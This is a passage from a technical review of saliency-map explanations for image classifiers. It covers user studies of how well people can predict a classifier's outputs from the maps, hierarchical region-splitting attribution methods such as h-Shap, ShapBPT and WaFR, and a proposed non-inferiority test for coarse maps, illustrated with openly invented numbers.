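| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The coarse maps worked best on photographs of huskies and wolves. In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 per cent of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen no maps. The background fills a large part of each photograph, so a blurry highlight is enough to show that the model relies on it.

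On the leaves, where veins and edges matter, the coarse maps lost their advantage. Only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. This is weak evidence that fine maps were better, because the gap between 1.11 and 1.10 is tiny, and people who had trained with the gradient and those who had trained with Grad-CAM both finished at 82.4 per cent.

No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a saliency map shows only where the important features are. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour mattered, and changing the size of the regions would not add that information. The researchers also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

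Grad-CAM and the gradient differ in much more than coarseness, because they also use different layers and calculations. The gradient and SmoothGrad provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because SmoothGrad starts from the same gradient and adds averaging. Averaging raised utility from 1.06 to 1.20 for huskies and wolves and made no difference for leaves. SmoothGrad scored lower than the gradient for foxes, but none of the differences there were significant. SmoothGrad still gives every pixel its own score, so this comparison does not test whether scoring whole regions helps people predict the model.

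Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had found less encouraging results with layer-wise relevance propagation. Its maps helped people notice some image features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting the network's output on new images.

### Reading the prediction from four maps

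In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), people could see the maps during the test. The paper reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four maps, each for a different species, without the species' names. They picked the species the network had predicted and the one they thought was correct. The table compares Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network with the maps of the patch-based BagNet. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

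| Task | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Find the prediction, when the network was right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Find the prediction, when the network was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |
| Find the correct species, when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Find the correct species, when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |

BagNet's scores were low even though its maps fully determine its prediction. The model adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest sum. People had to compare these sums by eye, and the maps for the leading species looked similar. A perfectly faithful map can therefore be of little use to people if reading it requires adding up many small values.

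Grad-CAM's maps were easier to use, but they came from a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate coarseness. Grad-CAM also did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people identified the network's prediction 48.0 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.6 per cent when it was wrong.

### Noticing the classifier's mistakes

Predicting a classifier's output is different from knowing whether that output is correct. When Kim and colleagues showed people one bird prediction at a time with a Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones, so the maps did little to help them spot errors. With BagNet, the figures were 75.6 and 57.6 per cent. Its maps were somewhat better for catching mistakes, even though they were worse for identifying the prediction.

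Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's labels. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask that keeps the class score high. A control group saw maps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

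On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network alone would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. People shown only its confidence were right 85 per cent of the time, and people shown maps, including the control group, were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time. People can apparently benefit from having the main object pointed out to them, so better decisions are weak evidence that they learned anything about the classifier.

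The maps did not help people with dog breeds. On a mix of ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the network, people's accuracy was 61.7 per cent without maps, 60.6 with Grad-CAM and 56.7 with Extremal Perturbation. Only the drop with Extremal Perturbation was significant. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the maps often highlighted a broad area of the dog's body without picking out a feature that could explain the label. This resembles the problem with the foxes, except that here a finer map might at least have narrowed the search for such a feature.

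Their study can't test that, because the main experiment had no fine-grained maps. They dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot in which the maps seemed too noisy to be useful, which is some evidence that pixel maps are hard to read.

### What people prefer

People prefer cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from three networks for 20 images of clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also picked the most comprehensible of the three.

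| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training and blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The preferred maps were at least as faithful by the ROAD removal test, with scores rising from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.23 on the clothing images. But the students' trust did not reflect accuracy, since the network with the most trusted maps made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the one with the least trusted maps. One student praised the smoothed maps because they matched the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. The study did not ask anyone to predict what a network would do.

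The participants in *HIVE* also valued explanations more than their results justified. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding 3.8 out of 5 before learning how well they had done, and 3.5 afterward.

### Whether faithfulness scores track human success

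In the picture-or-caption test, lower infidelity went with higher accuracy, and Yeh and colleagues take this as support for their measure. The agreement depends almost entirely on the fourth map, since the others differ by only one answer each. That map minimised infidelity for the same two halves people had to choose between, so the result shows that infidelity can predict people's accuracy when the perturbation matches the question.

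Deletion scores, chosen without regard to the question, were a worse guide to a map's utility. Colin and colleagues found a weak relation between the two that was, if anything, negative. Some of the least useful maps were among the most faithful by the deletion test. Part of the reason may be that deletion favours scattered pixels, which would penalise the coarse maps that helped most with huskies and wolves. Simplicity was a better predictor on that task, where maps that compressed to smaller JPEG files were more useful, but the relation was unclear for leaves.

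Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. also report that automatic scores barely correlated with people's performance. In Nguyen et al., the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. However, both teams scored the maps on how well they located the labelled object, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

All these studies compared whole methods, whose maps differ in faithfulness, coarseness and appearance at once. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead varied faithfulness directly. It used line graphs of artificial time series, so that people could not rely on what they knew about dogs or birds, and a simulated classifier whose decisions depended on a known stretch of each graph. The highlighted stretch overlapped the one the classifier used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each of 200 people saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 graphs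 with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more.

People predicted the model less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, with no further loss between 70 and 55. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Less correct highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, and only some did even with fully correct highlights. A few people predicted well but described the wrong pattern afterwards. People's ratings of the maps were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so high ratings for a flawed map are weak evidence that it helped.

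This is good evidence that faithfulness matters to people, but a small loss may still be harmless, and the evidence doesn't establish how much coarsening is harmless. A coarse map often highlights all of the right area along with much else, which is a different error from missing part of it.

### Region maps against pixel maps

In the most recent comparison of region maps with other maps, You and colleagues tested their Sum-of-Parts model in 2025 with the four-choice task from *HIVE*. Three people judged each of 100 ImageNet photographs. Sum-of-Parts was among the best methods, but most methods had similar accuracy and the error bars were large, so no method was clearly best.

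The display may have reduced the differences between the maps. People saw the highlighted areas outlined in black and the rest of the photograph covered in hatching, and the features were patches, so even Integrated Gradients lost its fine detail.

Other studies measure something else or change several things at once. *ConEx* (2026) describes a test in which 58 people saw a highlighted part of an image and picked the matching concept from five sets of examples. This measures whether people recognise what a region shows, which they could do perfectly without knowing how the classifier uses that region. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) sorts its methods into pixel-level and region-level groups, but the two groups also differ in how their scores are calculated.

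None of these studies isolates the effect of coarseness. To isolate it, researchers would have to show one group a pixel map and another group the same map averaged over regions, with the same classifier, images and colours, and ask both groups to predict the classifier's output. The results for huskies and leaves suggest that such a study should include at least one classifier that relies on something large and one that relies on something small, because a single task could make either map look better.

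## Choosing how coarse a map may be

A classifier may rely on a snowy background in one photograph and on the veins of a leaf in the next, so no single region size suits every image. Several methods therefore start with a few large regions and divide only those that seem to matter. Each method needs a rule for choosing which regions to divide, and most of these rules share the same weakness.

### Dividing regions by their Shapley values

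*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduced h-Shap, which cuts an image into four quadrants and treats them as the players in a game. Four players can form 16 combinations, so 16 runs of the classifier are enough for exact Shapley values. For each quadrant whose value exceeds a threshold, h-Shap hides the rest of the image, cuts the quadrant into four and repeats the calculation, until the squares reach a minimum size. The small squares that remain all get the same score, so the map marks locations without ranking them.

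If $k$ of the $n$ smallest squares matter, h-Shap needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs of the classifier. Finding one 8-pixel-wide square in an image 8,192 pixels wide takes 160 runs, while hiding every such square in turn would take more than a million.

The result equals the exact Shapley values if any one relevant square is enough for the classifier's decision. A detector of malaria in blood smears nearly meets this condition, because a single infected cell is enough to determine the label. The condition no longer holds once the squares are much smaller than a cell. In one malaria image, the map failed with squares of 5×5 pixels because the network could not recognise such a small piece of a cell.

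Ordinary photographs don't fit the condition well, because a network may need a dog's head and legs together. When Danese and colleagues ran h-Shap on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, its deletion score was much worse than that of random scores (0.332 against 0.152), and its insertion score was worse than that of the centre blob (0.513 against 0.576). Insertion favours solid blocks, so h-Shap probably did fail here.

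### Owen values on a tree of regions

Quadrants can cut straight through an object. *ShapBPT* instead builds its tree from the image, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}.$$

The merging continues until one region covers the whole picture. The tree, read from the top, then shows how to divide every region in two.

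The scores are Owen values. While a region's two halves join the game one at a time, every region on another branch is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. If region $T$ divides into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $Q$ is the part of the image already visible, the value of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

This averages the case where the other half is visible with the case where it is hidden. When the division stops, each pixel in a region gets an equal share of that region's effect.

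For example, suppose the tree for the earlier four-pixel classifier, $4x_1x_2+3x_3-3x_4$, first separates {1,2} from {3,4}. Revealing {1,2} adds 4 whether or not {3,4} is visible, so {1,2} scores 4 and {3,4} scores 0. Dividing {1,2} takes four more runs, two with {3,4} hidden and two with it visible. Pixels 1 and 2 each add nothing without the other and 4 with it, so each has an Owen value of 2. Dividing {3,4} would give values of 3 for pixel 3 and −3 for pixel 4.

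Each division takes two runs for each setting of the surrounding regions, and the number of settings doubles at every level. A full tree with 64 end regions needs 2,730 runs, so in practice the user limits the number of runs, and the order of division matters. *ShapBPT* describes two different orders. According to its main text, the method next divides the region with the largest total score, which puts {3,4} behind every region with a positive score. The pseudo-code in its appendix ignores the scores and ranks regions by a weight that halves with each division, so it would divide {3,4} as early as {1,2}. Anyone who uses the method to look for hidden effects should check which order the software follows.

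How much a colour-based tree helps depends on the evidence in the image. Danese and colleagues compared ShapBPT, which uses such a tree, with PartitionSHAP, which computes Owen values on a tree of rectangles, at similar budgets on 512-pixel images. ShapBPT located tumours more often but a small checkerboard target less often. The checkerboard's neighbouring squares differ sharply in colour, so ShapBPT's tree probably merges them late.

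### Searching a very large image

WaFR, the method of Danese and colleagues, uses a search for images larger than the classifier's normal input. It divides the image into 16 squares and blurs each in turn, replacing small blocks with their average colour. The effect of square $Q$ is the change in the class score,

$$\Delta(Q)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus Q}).$$

WaFR splits a square into four smaller ones if its absolute effect is more than a quarter of the largest at the same level. It repeats this until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget runs out. It then runs the classifier on 127 random masks to rank the parts of the image it left undivided.

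If the search opens at most $k$ squares at each of $\ell$ levels, it needs at most $17+4k\ell$ runs before those 127. An image 8,192 pixels wide has eight levels, so following a single target takes 49 runs, or 176 with the masks. Doubling the width adds one level and at most $4k$ runs. On artificial scenes with one target, WaFR ranked a pixel of the target first at least 99.5 per cent of the time at every width up to 8,192 pixels.

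A different opening rule can make the search much longer. HiPe, an earlier method, opens any region that scores above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores at its level. On 20 microscope slides, some with billions of pixels, HiPe needed a median of 88,997 runs, while WaFR's median on slides was 176. Changing the fill-in from blur to plain grey also lengthened WaFR's search on industrial photographs, from an average of 98 runs to 143, because more squares passed the threshold. The fill-in can therefore affect both the scores and which parts of the map are fine.

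Starting coarse doesn't always help. On 100 ordinary 224-pixel photographs, the search did worse on deletion, insertion and μFidelity than WaFR's alternative, which fits scores for 256 fixed patches to about 1,000 random masks. The search used only about 300 runs, which may explain part of the difference.

WaFR's maps are also easy to misread. On most images, WaFR gives negative scores to everything outside the small squares that its search singled out, so that only those squares have positive scores. A negative score outside the squares doesn't mean that the area lowers the class score.

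### What a search leaves closed

Most of these rules use a region's total effect to decide whether to divide it further. If the effects of a region's parts cancel, the total is near zero, so the search never divides that region. The next table applies each rule to this case and two others. "Redundant copies" means two targets in separate regions, either of which is enough for the classifier.

| Method | Parts cancel | Region lowers the score | Redundant copies |
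|---|---|---|---|
| h-Shap | Stays closed | Stays closed | Opens both |
| ShapBPT, largest score first | Opens late or never | Opens last or never | Opens both |
| ShapBPT, by weight | Opens | Opens | Opens both |
| WaFR | Stays closed | Opens if the effect is large | May miss either |

The right-hand column shows an advantage of Shapley and Owen values. Hiding one of two redundant copies doesn't change the classifier's output, so WaFR may not split the square containing that copy. A Shapley value also counts cases where the other copy is already hidden, and gives each copy half the credit. In practice the advantage was less clear. On scenes with two or four copies, Danese and colleagues found that WaFR, h-Shap and two other methods each recovered only 29 to 70 per cent of the copies. The trained networks may not have treated the copies as fully interchangeable.

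Knab and colleagues' version of LIME scores whole objects first, then adds the parts of the few highest-scoring objects and runs LIME again. Each added level requires another full LIME run, and an object whose parts have effects that cancel out is unlikely to rank high enough to be divided. Their main experiments stopped at whole objects, so they don't establish how well the second level works.

Schinagl and colleagues refine a map through further training rather than by dividing regions. Their network produces a map in one pass and can then train for a few more steps on the same image to improve the map's deletion and insertion scores. Three steps raised insertion from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered deletion from 0.138 to 0.121. Each step runs the classifier on 32 altered images if refinement samples the removal curves as densely as the original training did. Training ranks grid cells by their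 mean scores, so opposing effects within a cell can cancel here too.

### A procedure for testing a coarse map

Someone still has to check a coarse map after a search chooses its region sizes. The following procedure compares the map with the finer map it came from, or with a finer map from the same method.

1. **State the question and its scale.** "Does the classifier need the dog's collar?" calls for removing pieces about the size of a collar. Use the same pieces for both maps, and make sure they cut across the coarse map's regions. If the pieces are the regions themselves, averaging can't change the result and the coarse map passes automatically.
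2. **Fix the tolerated loss.** Decide how much faithfulness the coarse map may lose before looking at any results. A share of the fine map's advantage over a random map, measured on separate images, is easier to justify than a round number.
3. **Score both maps on the same images.** Rank the pieces by their total attribution under each map, remove them in that order, and subtract the coarse map's score from the fine map's for each image. Break ties at random and average over several orders.
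4. **Add a control with misplaced regions.** Turn the outlines of the coarse regions upside down and average the fine map over them. The control then has exactly as many regions as the coarse map, with the same sizes and shapes, but mostly in the wrong places. If it passes too, the test can't detect badly placed regions.
5. **Cut regions in half.** Choose some of the highest-scoring regions and some that score near zero. Cut each into halves of equal area, hide the halves one at a time, and compare the changes in output. Repeat with a cut at right angles, in case the first line divided two opposing effects evenly.
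6. **Change the fill-in and the removal order.** Use at least three fill-ins, and remove pieces from both ends of the ranking. Require the map to pass every time, so that nobody can choose a favourable setting afterwards.
7. **Report the spread over images.** Give the standard deviation and the number of images with large losses, as well as the mean.

Parts of this procedure come from published designs. Steps 3 and 4 build on Gong and colleagues' experiment with superpixels and random groups. Those groups matched the superpixels in number but not in size and scattered a region's pixels, so turning the outlines matches the superpixels more closely. Schinagl and colleagues averaged their results over three fill-ins and measured removal from both ends of the ranking. Danese and colleagues used paired comparisons and reported confidence intervals. The upside-down control, the cutting check and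 the combined pass rule are this report's proposals and still need testing on real maps.

The cutting check produces several patterns. The invented numbers below are drops in the probability of the label.

| Whole region hidden | One half hidden | Other half hidden | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | The evidence is spread over the region |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The classifier needs both halves |
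| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | Either half is enough |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Only one half matters |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The region is probably unimportant |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Two effects cancel |

In the top three rows, the two halves behave alike, so a single score for the region is reasonable. When only one half of an important region matters, the map is correct about the region but too coarse for anyone who needs to know which half. The last row is a more serious problem, because a reader would conclude that nothing in the region matters.

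A region can pass the check even if it contains smaller effects that cancel out. If four strips have effects of 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, a cut down the middle leaves a total of zero on each side, and so does a cut across all four. The check therefore supports the map only down to half the size of its regions.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a researcher finds no statistically significant difference in faithfulness between the coarse and fine maps, the coarse map may be as faithful as the fine one, or the study may have had too few images to detect a serious loss. The second explanation becomes more likely as the study gets smaller and noisier.

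Gong and colleagues wrote that superpixels do "not significantly drop the fidelity score". Their table gives only averages, without a standard deviation or a statistical test, so it can't show whether the worse deletion score for Integrated Gradients is acceptable. Danese and colleagues more carefully state that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence.

A *non-inferiority test*, a standard method in drug trials, asks whether the loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Let $D$ be the fine map's score minus the coarse map's for one image, so a positive $D$ is a loss. With $n$ images, mean loss $\bar D$, standard deviation $s$ and tolerated loss $\delta$, the coarse map passes if

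$$\bar D + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} < \delta.$$

The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound on the true mean loss. For a one-sided 95 per cent bound, $t$ is about 1.65 with many images and a little higher with few. A small or noisy study raises the bound and makes it harder for the coarse map to pass, so weak evidence now counts against the map.

Two invented studies show how far the tests can disagree, with a tolerated loss of 0.03:

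| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 | 2,500 |
| Mean loss | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Upper bound on the loss | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| Passes the non-inferiority test? | No | Yes |

The small study finds no significant difference, but the true loss could be more than three times the limit. The large study finds a real loss that is too small to matter.

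A researcher can also use the formula to work out how many images to collect. With the same standard deviation and limit, about 70 images give an 80 per cent chance of passing if the coarse map loses nothing. If it really loses 0.01, the same chance requires about 155.

These calculations assume that the images are independent. Crops from the same microscope slide are not independent, so counting each one separately makes the bound too low. When Danese and colleagues repeated their tests with related images grouped together, 94 of 99 comparisons in their main results kept the same outcome.

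### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know which parts of a photograph a classifier uses to recognise dogs, where each part is about 32 pixels wide. She has a pixel map for each of 200 independent photographs, and two candidate coarse maps. Map A averages the pixel scores over 49 superpixels, and map B averages them over 49 regions from another algorithm.

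She removes 32×32 squares, which cut across the regions of both maps, and measures the symmetric relevance gain, the area between the curves for the two removal orders. On separate photographs, the pixel map had an average gain of 0.30, and she tolerates a loss of up to a tenth of that, or 0.03. An improvement in one removal order can offset a loss in the other, so she applies the same limit to each order separately.

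For the cutting check, she picks three of the highest-scoring regions in each photograph and three at random from the ten that score closest to zero. With two cuts per region, this takes 30 runs of the classifier for each fill-in. A photograph fails if the two halves of any near-zero region differ in effect by more than 0.10, in the same direction with all three fill-ins. She allows fewer than 10 per cent of photographs to fail, and again requires the upper confidence bound to be below that limit.

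The table gives the worst result from the three fill-ins where they differ.

| Check | Requirement | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | – | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Standard deviation over images | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound on the mean loss | Below 0.03 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Upper bound in either removal order | Below 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Lower bound on the control's mean loss | Above 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
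| Photographs that fail the cutting check | – | 8 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Upper bound on that share | Below 10% | 7% | 35% |
| Photographs that lose more than 0.15 | Report only | 16 | 21 |

Map A passes every check, and map B fails only the cutting check. In one photograph where it fails, map B gives a region of sofa a score near zero, and hiding the whole region lowers the probability of "dog" by only 0.01. But hiding the half with a dog's lead lowers it by 0.18, and hiding the half with a cat toy raises it by 0.17. Someone using map B to look for shortcuts would therefore have ruled out the lead.

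This barely affects the comparison of average scores, because one misjudged region among 49 changes the removal order only slightly. On 16 photographs, even map A loses more than half of the pixel map's average gain, so its pass applies to the collection as a whole, not to every photograph. To explain a particular mistake, the auditor should repeat the cutting check on that photograph.

She could repair map B by dividing the regions that failed, but she would then need to test it on new photographs. If she keeps adjusting the regions and testing on the same 200, some version will eventually pass by luck.

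The cutting check could also be used to decide which regions to open in a search. A method that opened a region whenever its halves behaved differently would find the lead and the cat toy. But it would have to cut every region, even those that look unimportant. With 49 regions and two cuts each, that takes 196 runs at the first level. To catch effects that cancel at smaller scales, it would have to keep cutting everywhere, and would lose the reduction in runs that makes these searches practical on very large images.
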